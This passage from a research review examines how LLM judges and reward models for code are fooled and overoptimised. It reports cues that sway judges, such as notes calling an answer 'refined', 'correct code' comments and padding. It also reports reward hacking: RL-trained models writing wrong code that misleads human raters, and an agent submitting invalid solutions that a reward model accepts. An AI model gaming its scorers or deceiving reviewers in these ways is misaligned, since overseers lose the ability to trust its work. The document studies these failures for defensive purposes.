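A judge can also change its verdict when only the prompt around the code changes. In April 2026, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard's *Bias in the Loop* tested this on 5,352 pairs of answers from the CodeJudgeBench benchmark. One answer in each pair had passed verification and the other had failed, and the judge chose between them after reading a short note describing both. For example, one note described the first answer as a refined revision and the second as the original draft.

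The researchers ran two small open models with the right answer in first place and again with it in second place. The accuracy on pairs of generated programs was:

| Description of the first answer | Qwen3-4B, right answer first | Qwen3-4B, right answer second | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, right answer first | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, right answer second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 67.5% | 75.4% | 61.0% | 44.3% |
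| Confident, constructive tone | 76.4% | 66.9% | 92.6% | 8.4% |
| Refined revision | 76.7% | 65.5% | 86.9% | 16.8% |
| Extended and highly detailed | 57.6% | 80.2% | 30.4% | 72.1% |

With the note about a confident tone, Qwen2.5-Coder picked the first answer about 92% of the time, whether that answer was right or wrong. Even without a note, the model was hardly judging the code, since its two accuracies average 53%. Qwen3-4B's accuracies average 71% without a note, and the note moved them by only about 9 points in each direction. This fits the prediction from the invented example that a judge with little ability to find bugs will rely more on other cues. But Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict in only 44% of cases, and the accuracy figures leave out the rest, so the comparison between the two models is rough.

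The last row doesn't fit the usual idea of length bias as a simple preference for longer answers. Both models became less likely to pick an answer that the note called extended and detailed over one it called concise and to the point. Yet Gemini became more lenient as programs got longer. Being told that an answer is long is a different cue from reading a long answer, so a judge's reaction to the word "detailed" doesn't predict its reaction to extra code.

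Zhao and colleagues also tested a stronger GPT model, but report its accuracy only for when the right answer came first. It picked the right program in 80.0% of the code generation pairs without a note, and in 89.2% when a note called that program a refined revision. The rise may not reflect better judgment, because a preference for the first answer would also produce it. When the model had to choose the correct one of two unit tests, a note saying the right answer had rich formatting and engaging trivia lowered its accuracy from 77.5% to 61.0%.

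Repeating the judgment is a reasonable check for randomness, but it wouldn't have revealed this problem, because a judge can follow an irrelevant cue every time. With no note, the GPT model gave the same verdict on the unit tests in two runs 69.9% of the time. With the note about formatting and trivia, this rose to 81.6%, even though the verdicts were less accurate.

### Do trained reward models fall for the same edits?

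Paul and colleagues provide the closest test. They scored trained reward models on Aletheia-Adv, a set of pairs of correct and wrong programs with alterations of various kinds meant to fool automated judges. The middle column gives each model's accuracy on the correctness pairs in their own benchmark, for comparison, and the last column gives the range across C++, Java and Python:

| Reward model | Ordinary correctness pairs | Altered pairs |
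|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | 52–54% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87.3% | 57–58% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8% | 56–63% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7% | 62–65% |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4% | 72–75% |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3% | 81–83% |

The three general models score close to chance on the altered pairs. AceCodeRM-32B does worst on the ordinary pairs but beats both Athene and Skywork on the altered ones in all three languages. Its training labels came from test results and CodeScaler's came from verified solutions, and neither kind of label depends on whether a program sounds right. That may be why these two models do better on the altered pairs, although they may also have trained on problems more like those in Aletheia-Adv.

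The two columns use different programs, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of the alterations. Some models might have done poorly on the Aletheia-Adv programs even without the alterations. The results also combine all the alterations, so they don't show whether a "correct code" comment worsens a trained reward model's judgments more than a misleading variable name does.

Larger size seems to help the reward models, unlike in the experiments with LLM judges. The smallest Themis-RM, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 50–53% on the altered pairs, and accuracy rises steadily up to the 32-billion-parameter model. But Moon and colleagues measured how much an edit swayed each LLM judge, while Paul and colleagues measured the reward models' accuracy after the edits. A larger reward model can score higher on altered pairs by finding more bugs, even if the edits sway it just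 as much.

There is evidence that both trained reward models and LLM judges prefer longer answers, though RM-Bench added length through explanation and formatting, while Moon and colleagues added unused code. Comments also lowered accuracy for both, but CodeFavor's comments came with the programs, while Moon and colleagues inserted theirs. The evidence for separate effects of random variable names and of claims about the author's expertise comes only from LLM judges. Because developers build reward models from language models, similar effects are plausible in reward models, but training on preference pairs could strengthen or remove them.

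Some of the findings can't carry over directly to a scalar reward model. It reads one answer at a time, so it can't favour whichever comes first, and developers don't normally give it notes about where an answer came from. However, the policy could write a similar note itself, for example by opening its answer with the claim that it is a carefully refined solution. None of these experiments measured the effect of such a claim alone.

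### When a comment or a clear name is a merit

A preference for comments is sometimes justified. If two programs both work and one has a short comment explaining an unusual step, many raters will prefer that one for a good reason, and the score should reflect that. Clear names can also justify a higher score. In Program A, the name `seen` shows the next programmer what the set is for, which `x` would not. This difference should affect a reward model's score when its criterion prompt is for readability, but not when it is scoring correctness.

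General reward models combine everything into a single score, so the size of the preference for comments matters. Most users would want comments to decide between two working programs, but would not accept a broken program because it has better comments. In the invented example, m = 1.27 is harmless if comments are the only surface feature, but becomes a problem when other features add to it. The right size also depends on the user, because even experts disagree widely about comments.

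Comments can be reasonable evidence of correctness if careful programmers both write more of them and make fewer mistakes. Commented programs would then be correct more often, and a judge that can't find the bug would do better by counting comments than by guessing. This works only while the comments result from care. Anyone can type "correct code", so those words are very weak evidence, yet they affected the judges more than most of the other edits did.

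Moon and colleagues' edits also differ in how clearly the judges were wrong to react to them. Long random names have no merit on any criterion, so a judge that becomes more lenient because of them is biased. Unused functions make a program harder to maintain, so a judge of overall quality should mark it down for them. Comments describing the wrong task are also a defect, and a reviewer on a real project would be right to reject the program until someone fixed them. Reacting to either of these two defects was wrong only because the judges were asked whether the code worked.

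A comment's value also depends on whether it is true. "Remove duplicates, keeping the original order" would be a helpful comment above Program A. The same comment above Program B would mislead readers, so it should lower the readability score and not raise the correctness score. A reward model has to determine what the code does to tell the two cases apart.

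## What happens to code when a model is trained to raise a learned score?

A reward model's mistakes do more harm during training than on a fixed test set. A program that the reward model scores too highly is only one error among hundreds on a test set, but during training that score teaches the policy to write more programs like it.

Training against a learned score can improve a model's code. It raised the coding results of Wang and colleagues' Llama model, and *CodeScaler* also reports gains. Overoptimisation sets in later, when the score keeps rising but the code stops improving or gets worse.

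### How a rare error takes over

Suppose a policy writes a correct program for a request 30% of the time, and the reward model scores those programs 2. Another 69% of its programs are wrong in ordinary ways and score 1. The last 1% are also wrong, but score 3 because they have some feature that the reward model badly misjudges.

This reward model would look excellent on a test set. It scores the correct program higher in 69 out of 70 pairs of correct and wrong programs from the policy, an accuracy of 98.6%.

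With best-of-n, the user gets a misjudged program whenever at least one of the n programs is of that kind. The user gets a correct program only if there are no misjudged ones and at least one correct one, which has a probability of 0.99^n − 0.69^n:

| Programs generated (n) | Average score of the chosen program | Chance that it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.32 | 30% |
| 4 | 1.81 | 73% |
| 10 | 2.07 | 88% |
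| 100 | 2.63 | 37% |
| 300 | 2.95 | 5% |

The reward model works as intended up to n = 10. Beyond that, a larger n mostly gives the rare error more chances to appear, and someone looking only at the score would think all was well.

Errors in the score don't always cause quality to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that is the true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of any increase in the score is a real gain in quality. Selecting harder is then wasteful, but it never lowers quality. Quality falls only if the errors are rare and large, as in the example, or get worse as programs become more unusual.

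Real scorers for code can have this problem. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to choose among up to 32 attempts by a coding agent (a system that works on a software project over many steps), using labels from test results rather than human preferences. As the number of attempts grew, reward models trained on more than 20,000 examples generally chose better, but some trained on fewer than 5,000 chose worse. The researchers attribute the decline to the growing number of unfamiliar attempts, since one wrong attempt with a very high score is enough to decide the outcome.

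### How far a policy can move before quality falls

Measuring how quality rises and falls during training would have required a huge number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimised a policy against the smaller models while tracking the large model's score. The requests were general instructions, not specifically coding tasks.

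In both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the large model's score rose and then fell. The researchers plotted it against how far the policy had drifted from the starting model. Drift here is the average of the logarithm in the drift penalty from the first section. For best-of-n, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 2.5 for n = 32. With d as the square root of the drift, and g and h as constants that depend on the reward model, the results for best-of-n fit a simple formula:

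gain in quality = d × (g − h × d)

The gain is largest at d = g/2h and disappears at d = g/h, where the drift is four times as large. If quality peaked at n = 32, the gain would disappear only at about n = 60,000, so going past the peak does fairly little harm at the sizes people normally use. Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit on drift, because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Without a penalty, the drift grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

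More comparisons delay the peak, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the gain in a simplified model, where the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution:

gain in quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread in quality, K is the drift allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a new request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further drift can't raise the limit. If Nvidia collected ten times as many code comparisons as the 8,857 in HelpSteer3-Preference, the limit would, by this formula, rise by only 11% for p = 1, or by about 20% for p = 0.01.

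Their experiments fit this pattern. They trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using requests that included code, and chose the best of up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest reward model, the peak gain closely followed the square root of ln M (R² = 0.992). It followed ln M itself nearly as well (0.990), so the exact curve is uncertain, but a straight line in M fit badly (0.571).

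Both experiments probably underestimate overoptimisation, because they measured "true" quality with another learned score. Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which did only slightly better than chance on the altered code pairs in Paul and colleagues' tests. If the small reward models copied its weaknesses, a policy that exploited those weaknesses would have appeared to improve.

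### What the drift penalty prevents

The drift penalty's effect on the invented example is easy to calculate. Aouad and colleagues note that the policy with the highest penalised reward is the original policy with each program's probability multiplied by an exponential of its score, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. In the first section's notation, the multiplier is e^(score/β).

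| Strength of the penalty (β) | Correct programs | Misjudged programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

With β = 0.1, the penalty has little effect. Writing the misjudged program every time instead of 1% of the time incurs a penalty of 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46, but that program scores one point higher than a correct one. A strong penalty keeps the misjudged program from dominating, but it also leaves the policy writing many of the ordinary wrong programs it started with, because it limits changes that improve the code as well as changes that exploit a scoring error.

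Gao and colleagues found in experiments that quality depended on how far the policy had drifted, regardless of the penalty for drifting, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. At the same drift, runs with a penalty reached a higher learned score but no higher quality. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

### Programs that fool hurried raters

Wen and colleagues tested what happens to human judgment when a model is trained on a reward that imitates it. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B on reference solutions to programming problems, then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Ten students judged programs that the model wrote for 250 problems before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version wrote each program. They had ten minutes per program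 and earned up to $9 for a confident correct verdict.

After training, the share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the programs were hardly any more likely to be correct. The share of wrong verdicts rose by almost the same amount, from 31.3% to 45.7%, as would happen if nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, the students approved 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones.

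The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain their higher error rate. The rate rose for nine of the ten students, although with so few people the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a student tried, but afterwards they could pass all three to five of the student's tests. They also contained fewer snippets that might read past the end of a list, which was one of the first things the students looked for.

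The wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more possible paths through the code. In one example, both versions of the model got the same problem wrong. The earlier version put the faulty logic in a short function called `check`, where the students could easily find the mistake. The trained version's program had no helper functions, only nested loops and conditions. It passed every test the students wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program.

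The reward gave no credit for readable code, so training could make the code less readable without lowering its score. When the students couldn't follow the logic, they relied even more on a few simple tests, the same way of judging code that the reward imitated.

### How far the result applies to learned scores

Wen and colleagues used a two-test reward as a substitute for a learned reward model, so their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a reward can agree with hurried raters about as well as they agree with each other and still train a model to write incorrect programs that they accept. The raters' mistakes follow a pattern, and the policy can learn that pattern without interacting with the raters.

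The loss of readability may not carry over to training with a reward model that reads the code, because comments and layout can affect its score but can't affect the results of two tests. If the reward model has learned to favor well-presented answers, training against it might produce wrong programs that are well commented and easy to read. Such programs could fool people just as well as wrong programs that are hard to read.

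Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the model using all the tests for each problem as the reward. In a smaller study on 160 of the problems, correctness improved and false approvals rose much less than with the two-test reward. This suggests the main problem was the weak reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

In the ICLR Blogposts critique *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll identify other possible causes in the experiment's code. The training setup truncated roughly a third of the programming prompts, so the policy may have lacked information it needed. It also limited each program to 384 tokens, which could have rewarded dense code directly. When the three researchers fixed similar and more severe faults in the study's question-answering experiment, the misleading behaviour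 disappeared, but they did not rerun the programming experiment.

In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, the critics say they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the programming effect. That seems right. The run with all the tests probably had the same length limits, and if so, those limits did not stop the model from learning to write more correct code. The token limit is a more serious problem for the readability finding because it is a simple alternative explanation for the missing helper functions. In the same post, the original authors reply that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs.

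### A quality score that improved code

Optimising a score for code quality can also make code better. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, combined existing analysis tools with their own checks to look for problems such as unused code, weak encryption and missing documentation. Their program gives each problem a weight, from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical fault, and calculates:

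quality = 1 / (1 + total weight of the problems found)

Three small models were trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each request, and training favors those with above-average rewards. Half of the reward came from the quality score, 30% from the share of tests passed and 20% from correct formatting. A control version of each model was trained without the quality score.

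| Model | Quality, control | Quality, with quality reward | Tests passed, control | Tests passed, with quality reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 56.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 30.5% | 21.7% |

Human evaluators, who did not know which model wrote each program, preferred the programs from the Qwen model trained on quality in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. These programs were also shorter on average. The evaluators' preference is good evidence that people agreed with the score, although some of them may have been responding to the improvement in correctness.

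The paper concludes that correctness did not suffer, which is true for Qwen and Llama but not for OLMo. The weights in the reward may explain the drop in OLMo's correctness. A program that passes no tests but has no detected problems scores 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, which is more than a fully correct program with one medium problem (weight 2.5), which scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5/3.5, or about 0.64. It may be easier for a weak model to raise its reward by avoiding detected problems than by writing correct code.

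One example in the paper also shows that some of the style changes can matter little. The control model wrote a function that included code to catch an index error that could never occur. The model trained on quality left this code out but added a check for an empty list, which the rest of its function already handled correctly.

This score comes from fixed rules, so a confident explanation can't raise it, and the tests provide a separate signal for correctness. Like the score in Wen and colleagues' experiment, it wasn't learned from human comparisons. Training used only 200 problems, and it's unclear whether people would still agree with the score after much longer training.

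### Measured effects of learned rewards

Training against learned code rewards has made answers shorter in some cases and longer in others. In *SWE-World* (2026), a coding agent was trained against a reward model that gave its verdicts without first reasoning in writing. After about 20 training steps, the agent's attempts became drastically shorter because it had learned to submit brief, invalid solutions that the reward model marked as correct. This did not happen in the main run, where the reward model reasoned before its verdict.

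Shum and colleagues found that a reward model can do well in a best-of-n test and still cause reinforcement learning to fail. Two of their reward models improved an agent's results by nearly the same amount, 4.7% and 4.5%, when used to choose among its attempts. In reinforcement learning, one led to steady improvement, while training with the other became unstable and collapsed.

Best-of-n depends only on which attempt scores highest, but reinforcement learning uses the scores of all the attempts. The reward model that failed was worse overall at separating successful attempts from failed ones, and its scores predicted the probability of success poorly. The comparison included only two models, so it can't show which weakness mattered more. The measure of separation also pooled attempts at different tasks, so it may partly reflect differences between tasks that don't affect training.

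In a later experiment, Shum and colleagues compared a model trained with a poorly calibrated reward to one trained with their final reward model. The first solved 21.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real software problems in several programming languages, and the second solved 33.0%. On Terminal Bench, which tests command-line work, the first scored 15.0% and the second 31.3%.

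The clearest case of code getting longer comes from the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, trained policies to build web pages and rewarded them with scores from LLM judges. When the judges saw only fixed material, such as the source code and screenshots, the policies wrote more and more CSS and JavaScript to raise their scores. Training with a judge that also received recordings of the page in use led to higher test scores and code of stable length.

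This judge probably resists padding because evidence of whether the buttons worked made the amount of code matter less to the score. The Qwen Team says it resists padding because its reward depends on how the page behaves and not on the source code, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the judge reads the source code too. These were prompted judges, not reward models trained on preference pairs, but reward models that favor long answers could easily encourage padding too.

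Developers also complain that AI models comment on every line and handle errors that can't happen. These complaints are only anecdotal evidence about the effect of learned scores, because none of these experiments counted comments or error handlers during training. A reward model's preference for comments could explain the extra comments, but models can also pick up such habits from the code they were first trained on or from developers' instructions.

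### Do stronger models exploit a score more?

The Qwen Team claims more broadly that no fixed reward can stay effective as policies become more capable. Gao and colleagues' results don't support this. Their policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked in quality at almost the same drift and had nearly the same gap between learned score and quality. But those were 2022 models writing single answers. An agent that can run commands and try many approaches has far more ways to find a scorer's mistakes, so the Qwen Team may well be right about current models.

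This concern is one reason the team chose not to build a reward model from its users' feedback. Instead, it collected 125,528 work sessions between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant, and had a language model label each engineer's reply as positive, neutral or negative. Excluding the opening requests, only 3.5% of replies were positive, since people tend to move on when the code works, and 20.0% were negative.

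The team then trained a model directly on these labels, raising the probability of responses that engineers had approved and lowering the probability of those they had rejected. This model solved 59.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 54.2% for a model trained to imitate the sessions without the labels. The team did not train a reward model on the same feedback, so the result doesn't show that one would have done worse.

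Training without a separate reward model still risks overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, but did not test them on code. As the policy drifted further from its starting point, its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, followed the same kind of curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

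## When is a learned reward more useful than running tests?

A test-based reward avoids many of the problems with learned scores. Program B, the `dedupe` function that loses the order, fails a test with the list 3, 1, 3, 2 however good its comments and explanation are. Tests also take little compute to run once someone has written them, and a pass means the same thing for every request, unlike a Bradley–Terry score.

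Some developers use only test results as the reward. The model in *Kimi-Dev* (2025), which repairs bugs in real projects, received a reward of 1 if its change passed every test and 0 otherwise, with no credit for formatting or for the steps it took.

If a problem has no tests, a language model can write them. For *ACECODER*, GPT-4o-mini rewrote about 124,000 programming questions and proposed around 20 tests for each. A stronger model then wrote a solution to each question, and the developers deleted every test that this solution failed. They also dropped questions with fewer than five tests left, leaving 1.38 million tests for about 87,000 questions. A mistake in the stronger model's solution can make this filter keep wrong tests and delete correct ones. If the stronger model had answered the `dedupe` question with Program B, the filter would have deleted the test that catches Program B's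 error.

### What tests miss

Tests written by people have faults too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built from real changes to software projects, are broken. Some tests require details that the request never mentioned, so correct programs fail. Others check so little that an incomplete program passes. OpenAI attributes the overly strict tests to the fact that programmers wrote them to check one particular change, not every valid solution. Training tasks taken from project histories in the same way probably have similar faults.

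A test also needs code that runs. Program C from the blog example crashes without the file `utils/lists.py`, so testing it requires a working copy of the project with the right libraries installed. Testing code that charges credit cards requires a simulated payment service. A reward model can score code without any of this setup, although it can't tell whether Program C works unless it has the project's files.

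If a policy makes eight attempts at a hard problem and all of them fail, each gets a reward of 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding the share of tests passed does not reliably beat this all-or-nothing reward. Their explanation is that a program that passes most of its tests isn't necessarily close to a correct one, and that partly correct programs can produce training updates that cancel out.

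Finally, tests of a program's output can't measure readability or design, so they can't distinguish Programs C and D, which return the same list. They detect a security flaw only if someone has written a test that exploits it. For example, a login function that pastes the username directly into a database query works for every ordinary username. AceCodeRM-32B's low accuracy on readability suggests that training a reward model on test results doesn't fill these gaps by itself.

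### Does training on weak tests produce worse code?

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured what happens when a policy trains on tests that accept wrong programs. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparison and the standard for judging it before collecting the data.

Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. In one version, programs earned the reward by passing the original tests, about three per problem. In the other, they had to pass about 105 automatically generated tests per problem instead. Everything else was the same, and Zhang ran each version five times, for 400 steps per run.

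On 292 new problems, the model trained on the larger test sets scored 0.20 percentage points higher (90% interval: −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang had decided in advance to accept harm of less than 1.5 points, and the result was well within that limit. Both versions improved on the original model.

That is surprising, because many programs rewarded for passing the original tests failed the larger set. Before training, Zhang had checked the tests by sampling 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counting how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. On the 77 training problems where this check revealed a weakness, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the other problems.

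Zhang classified all 2,821 of these programs and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong (95% interval: 36% to 61%). The rest included correct programs that faulty tests in the larger test sets had rejected, and programs that had merely run out of time.

GRPO's credit assignment helps explain why the damage was so small. If a correct program and a wrong one both pass, they get the same reward, so training doesn't favor either one. Training reinforces wrong programs exclusively only if every passing program in a group is wrong. Judged by the larger test sets, this happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one pass. The share of wrong programs among the rewarded ones did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes.

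Two other small models gave broadly similar results, and the share did not grow when Zhang trained those two for 800 steps. But none of the models had more than 1.5 billion parameters, and the problems were short. A stronger model might pass weak tests in ways that these models never tried, and training with Wen and colleagues' two-test reward produced wrong programs that people were more likely to mistake for correct ones.

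The check may be the most useful result for developers. Its estimate of how weak each problem's tests were had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that later failed the larger set. About half of these programs came from 18 of the 250 problems, so a developer could repair a few test suites before training instead of replacing them all.

A model that reads the code can also catch some wrong programs that pass the tests. In a separate exploratory experiment, Zhang asked two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to rate the small models' programs without running them. Given a correct program and a wrong one that had passed the original tests, GPT-5.6 would rate the correct one higher about 96% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 89%.

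When DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated programs it had written, the figure fell to 62%, not far above guessing. Another strong model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, reached 64% on its own programs. The results changed little when each model rated the other's programs, so bias towards their own work probably wasn't the main cause. Strong models' mistakes seem to be harder for any reader to spot. A learned score is therefore a good supplement to weak tests when the judge is much stronger than the policy, but a lab training its best model has no stronger judge to use.

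### Would maintainers accept code that passes the tests?

In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR compared test results with maintainers' judgments. Four maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers accepted each change or requested revisions without knowing who or what had written it.

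The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so if the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 35 points without it. About half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

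Some of the rejected changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't fix the reported problem, so the tests had missed functional faults as well as poorly written code. GPT-5's changes had more quality problems than those of the recent Claude models, a kind of difference that a pass rate doesn't measure.

The gap may be smaller in practice, because the models had only one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and later models may do better. METR also did not test whether a reward model could predict the maintainers' decisions, so the study does not show whether a learned score can fill the gap.

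METR also had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests. The changes covered 27 issues, and only one issue had an acceptable change. Failing the tests on SWE-bench Verified is therefore strong evidence that a change is bad, while passing them is much weaker evidence that it is good. People had screened that benchmark to remove unfair tests, so a failure is probably weaker evidence on a benchmark like SWE-Bench Pro.

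### Training on a learned score instead of tests

The strongest result for learned scores comes from *CodeScaler*, released in February 2026, but its reward model depends on tests too. Its developers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with a test-based reward on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 contest problems with verified tests, and kept the programs the model wrote during training. Programs that passed every test became the preferred answers, while programs that failed any test, along with solutions to the wrong problem, became the rejected ones.

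They then trained new policies with either the learned score or the tests as the reward. They did this on DeepCoder and on two problem sets with machine-written tests, KodCode and rStarCoder. The table gives the average share of correct programs on four benchmarks:

| Training problems | Size of policy | Trained on tests | Trained on CodeScaler's score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
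| DeepCoder | 8B | 37.0% | 38.6% | +1.6 |
| KodCode | 8B | 33.5% | 35.3% | +1.7 |
| rStarCoder | 8B | 35.4% | 36.1% | +0.6 |
| DeepCoder | 14B | 39.1% | 43.3% | +4.2 |
| KodCode | 14B | 37.7% | 39.4% | +1.7 |
| rStarCoder | 14B | 38.4% | 40.6% | +2.2 |

The learned score did better in 21 of the 24 comparisons. In the other three, the 8B policy lost 0.1 points on MBPP after training on DeepCoder and 2.7 points after training on rStarCoder, and the 14B policy lost 0.6 points on CodeContests after training on rStarCoder.

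A model trained on test results can be a better reward than the tests themselves. The developers explain this by saying that the score still separates the attempts when they all pass or all fail. That is plausible, but the reward model also carries information from an entire earlier training run, and the policy trained only on tests didn't have that information.

On KodCode and rStarCoder, the learned score had another advantage, because the reward model was trained using DeepCoder's verified tests, and the tests it was compared with were weaker. The developers also trained a version on programs labelled by KodCode's tests and used it to train an 8B policy on rStarCoder. That policy scored 28.2% on CodeContests and 11.6% on CodeForces, below the 29.4% and 13.2% reached by training with rStarCoder's own tests, but it was slightly ahead on LiveCodeBench (23.8% against 23.3%). So the learned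 score seems to have helped mostly by extending the benefit of good tests to problems that lacked them.

A learned reward is still useful because it also works on problems with no tests. Adding 20,000 such problems to DeepCoder raised the 8B policy's average from 38.6% to 39.6%. The gain is small, but a test-based reward couldn't have used these problems until someone wrote tests for them.

Most reward models would be a poor replacement for tests. The 8B policy on DeepCoder averaged 29.3% with rewards from the general Skywork model, 33.2% with the 7B AceCodeRM, and 37.0% with tests.

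*ACECODER*'s own results are less favourable to learned scores than CodeScaler's. Its developers trained three policies with AceCodeRM-7B as the reward and the same three with tests, and averaged the results over several benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before training | Trained on AceCodeRM's score | Trained on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6% | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4% | 49.1% | 52.3% |
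| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2% | 55.3% | 55.9% |

The only large difference is in the second row, where tests did better. With the learned reward, that policy rose from 61.6% to 83.5% on HumanEval, a set of short exercises, but fell from 28.7% to 25.7% on the harder LiveCodeBench. The developers suspect that the policy was exploiting the reward model's errors. The reward model's training labels may also have been worse than CodeScaler's, since they came from machine-written tests and a program could be labeled as preferred if it passed just over 80% of them.

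### Choosing among finished programs

The comparison is different for best-of-n, where speed matters more. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents CURE, in which one model writes both the candidate programs and the tests, and the method selects the program that passes the most tests. This works because a wrong program rarely passes a wrong test. It is less reliable if many tests are wrong, if the request is ambiguous, or if the program outputs only yes or no, since a wrong program then often gives the expected answer by chance.

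*CodeScaler* reports that its reward model chose among eight programs about as accurately as CURE, in about a tenth of the time. On 467 CodeForces problems, CURE took 3.2 seconds per problem and CodeScaler took 0.31, not counting the time to write the programs. CURE spent about two-thirds of its time writing tests. If the tests had already existed, running them would have taken about 1.1 seconds, and CodeScaler would have been only about 3.5 times as fast. The paper does not report a similar comparison for training.

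*ACECODER* reports how well a perfect choice would do in best-of-n, but it does not compare its reward model with tests. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 40.9% with one answer per problem. Using AceCodeRM-32B to choose among 64 answers raised the average to 49.8%, while always picking a correct program when there was one would have raised it to 72.3%. The reward model therefore achieved a little over a quarter of the possible gain, and good tests could have achieved much more.

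### Combining tests with a learned score

Developers can use both a learned reward and a test reward, but simply adding them can go wrong. Suppose the `dedupe` request has four tests, using the lists `[1, 2, 2, 3]` and `[3, 1, 3, 2]`, a list with one item, and an empty list. Program B passes three of them. Suppose also that a reward model scores the quality of each answer from 0 to 1, and the policy has added a false comment and a polished explanation to Program B.

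The plain reward in this table is the share of tests passed plus the quality score. The capped reward is the same, except that a program that fails any test can't get more than 1:

| Answer | Tests passed | Quality score | Plain reward | Capped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 4 of 4 | 0.3 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Program A with a helpful comment | 4 of 4 | 0.8 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Program B with a false comment and explanation | 3 of 4 | 0.9 | 1.65 | 1.00 |

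If the policy writes the plain Program A half of the time and the decorated Program B the other half, the average reward without the cap is 1.475. Program B scores above that average and Program A below it, so training makes Program B, the wrong program, more likely. With the cap, the average is 1.15 and training makes Program A more likely. The cap prevents the policy from making up for a failed test with presentation, but the quality score still determines which of two passing programs gets the higher reward.

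The cap depends on how good the tests are. Without the test on 3, 1, 3, 2, Program B would pass everything and get 1.90, the highest reward of the three. An unfair test, on the other hand, caps correct programs. And if every attempt fails, the quality score can still rank the most convincing wrong program highest, despite the cap.

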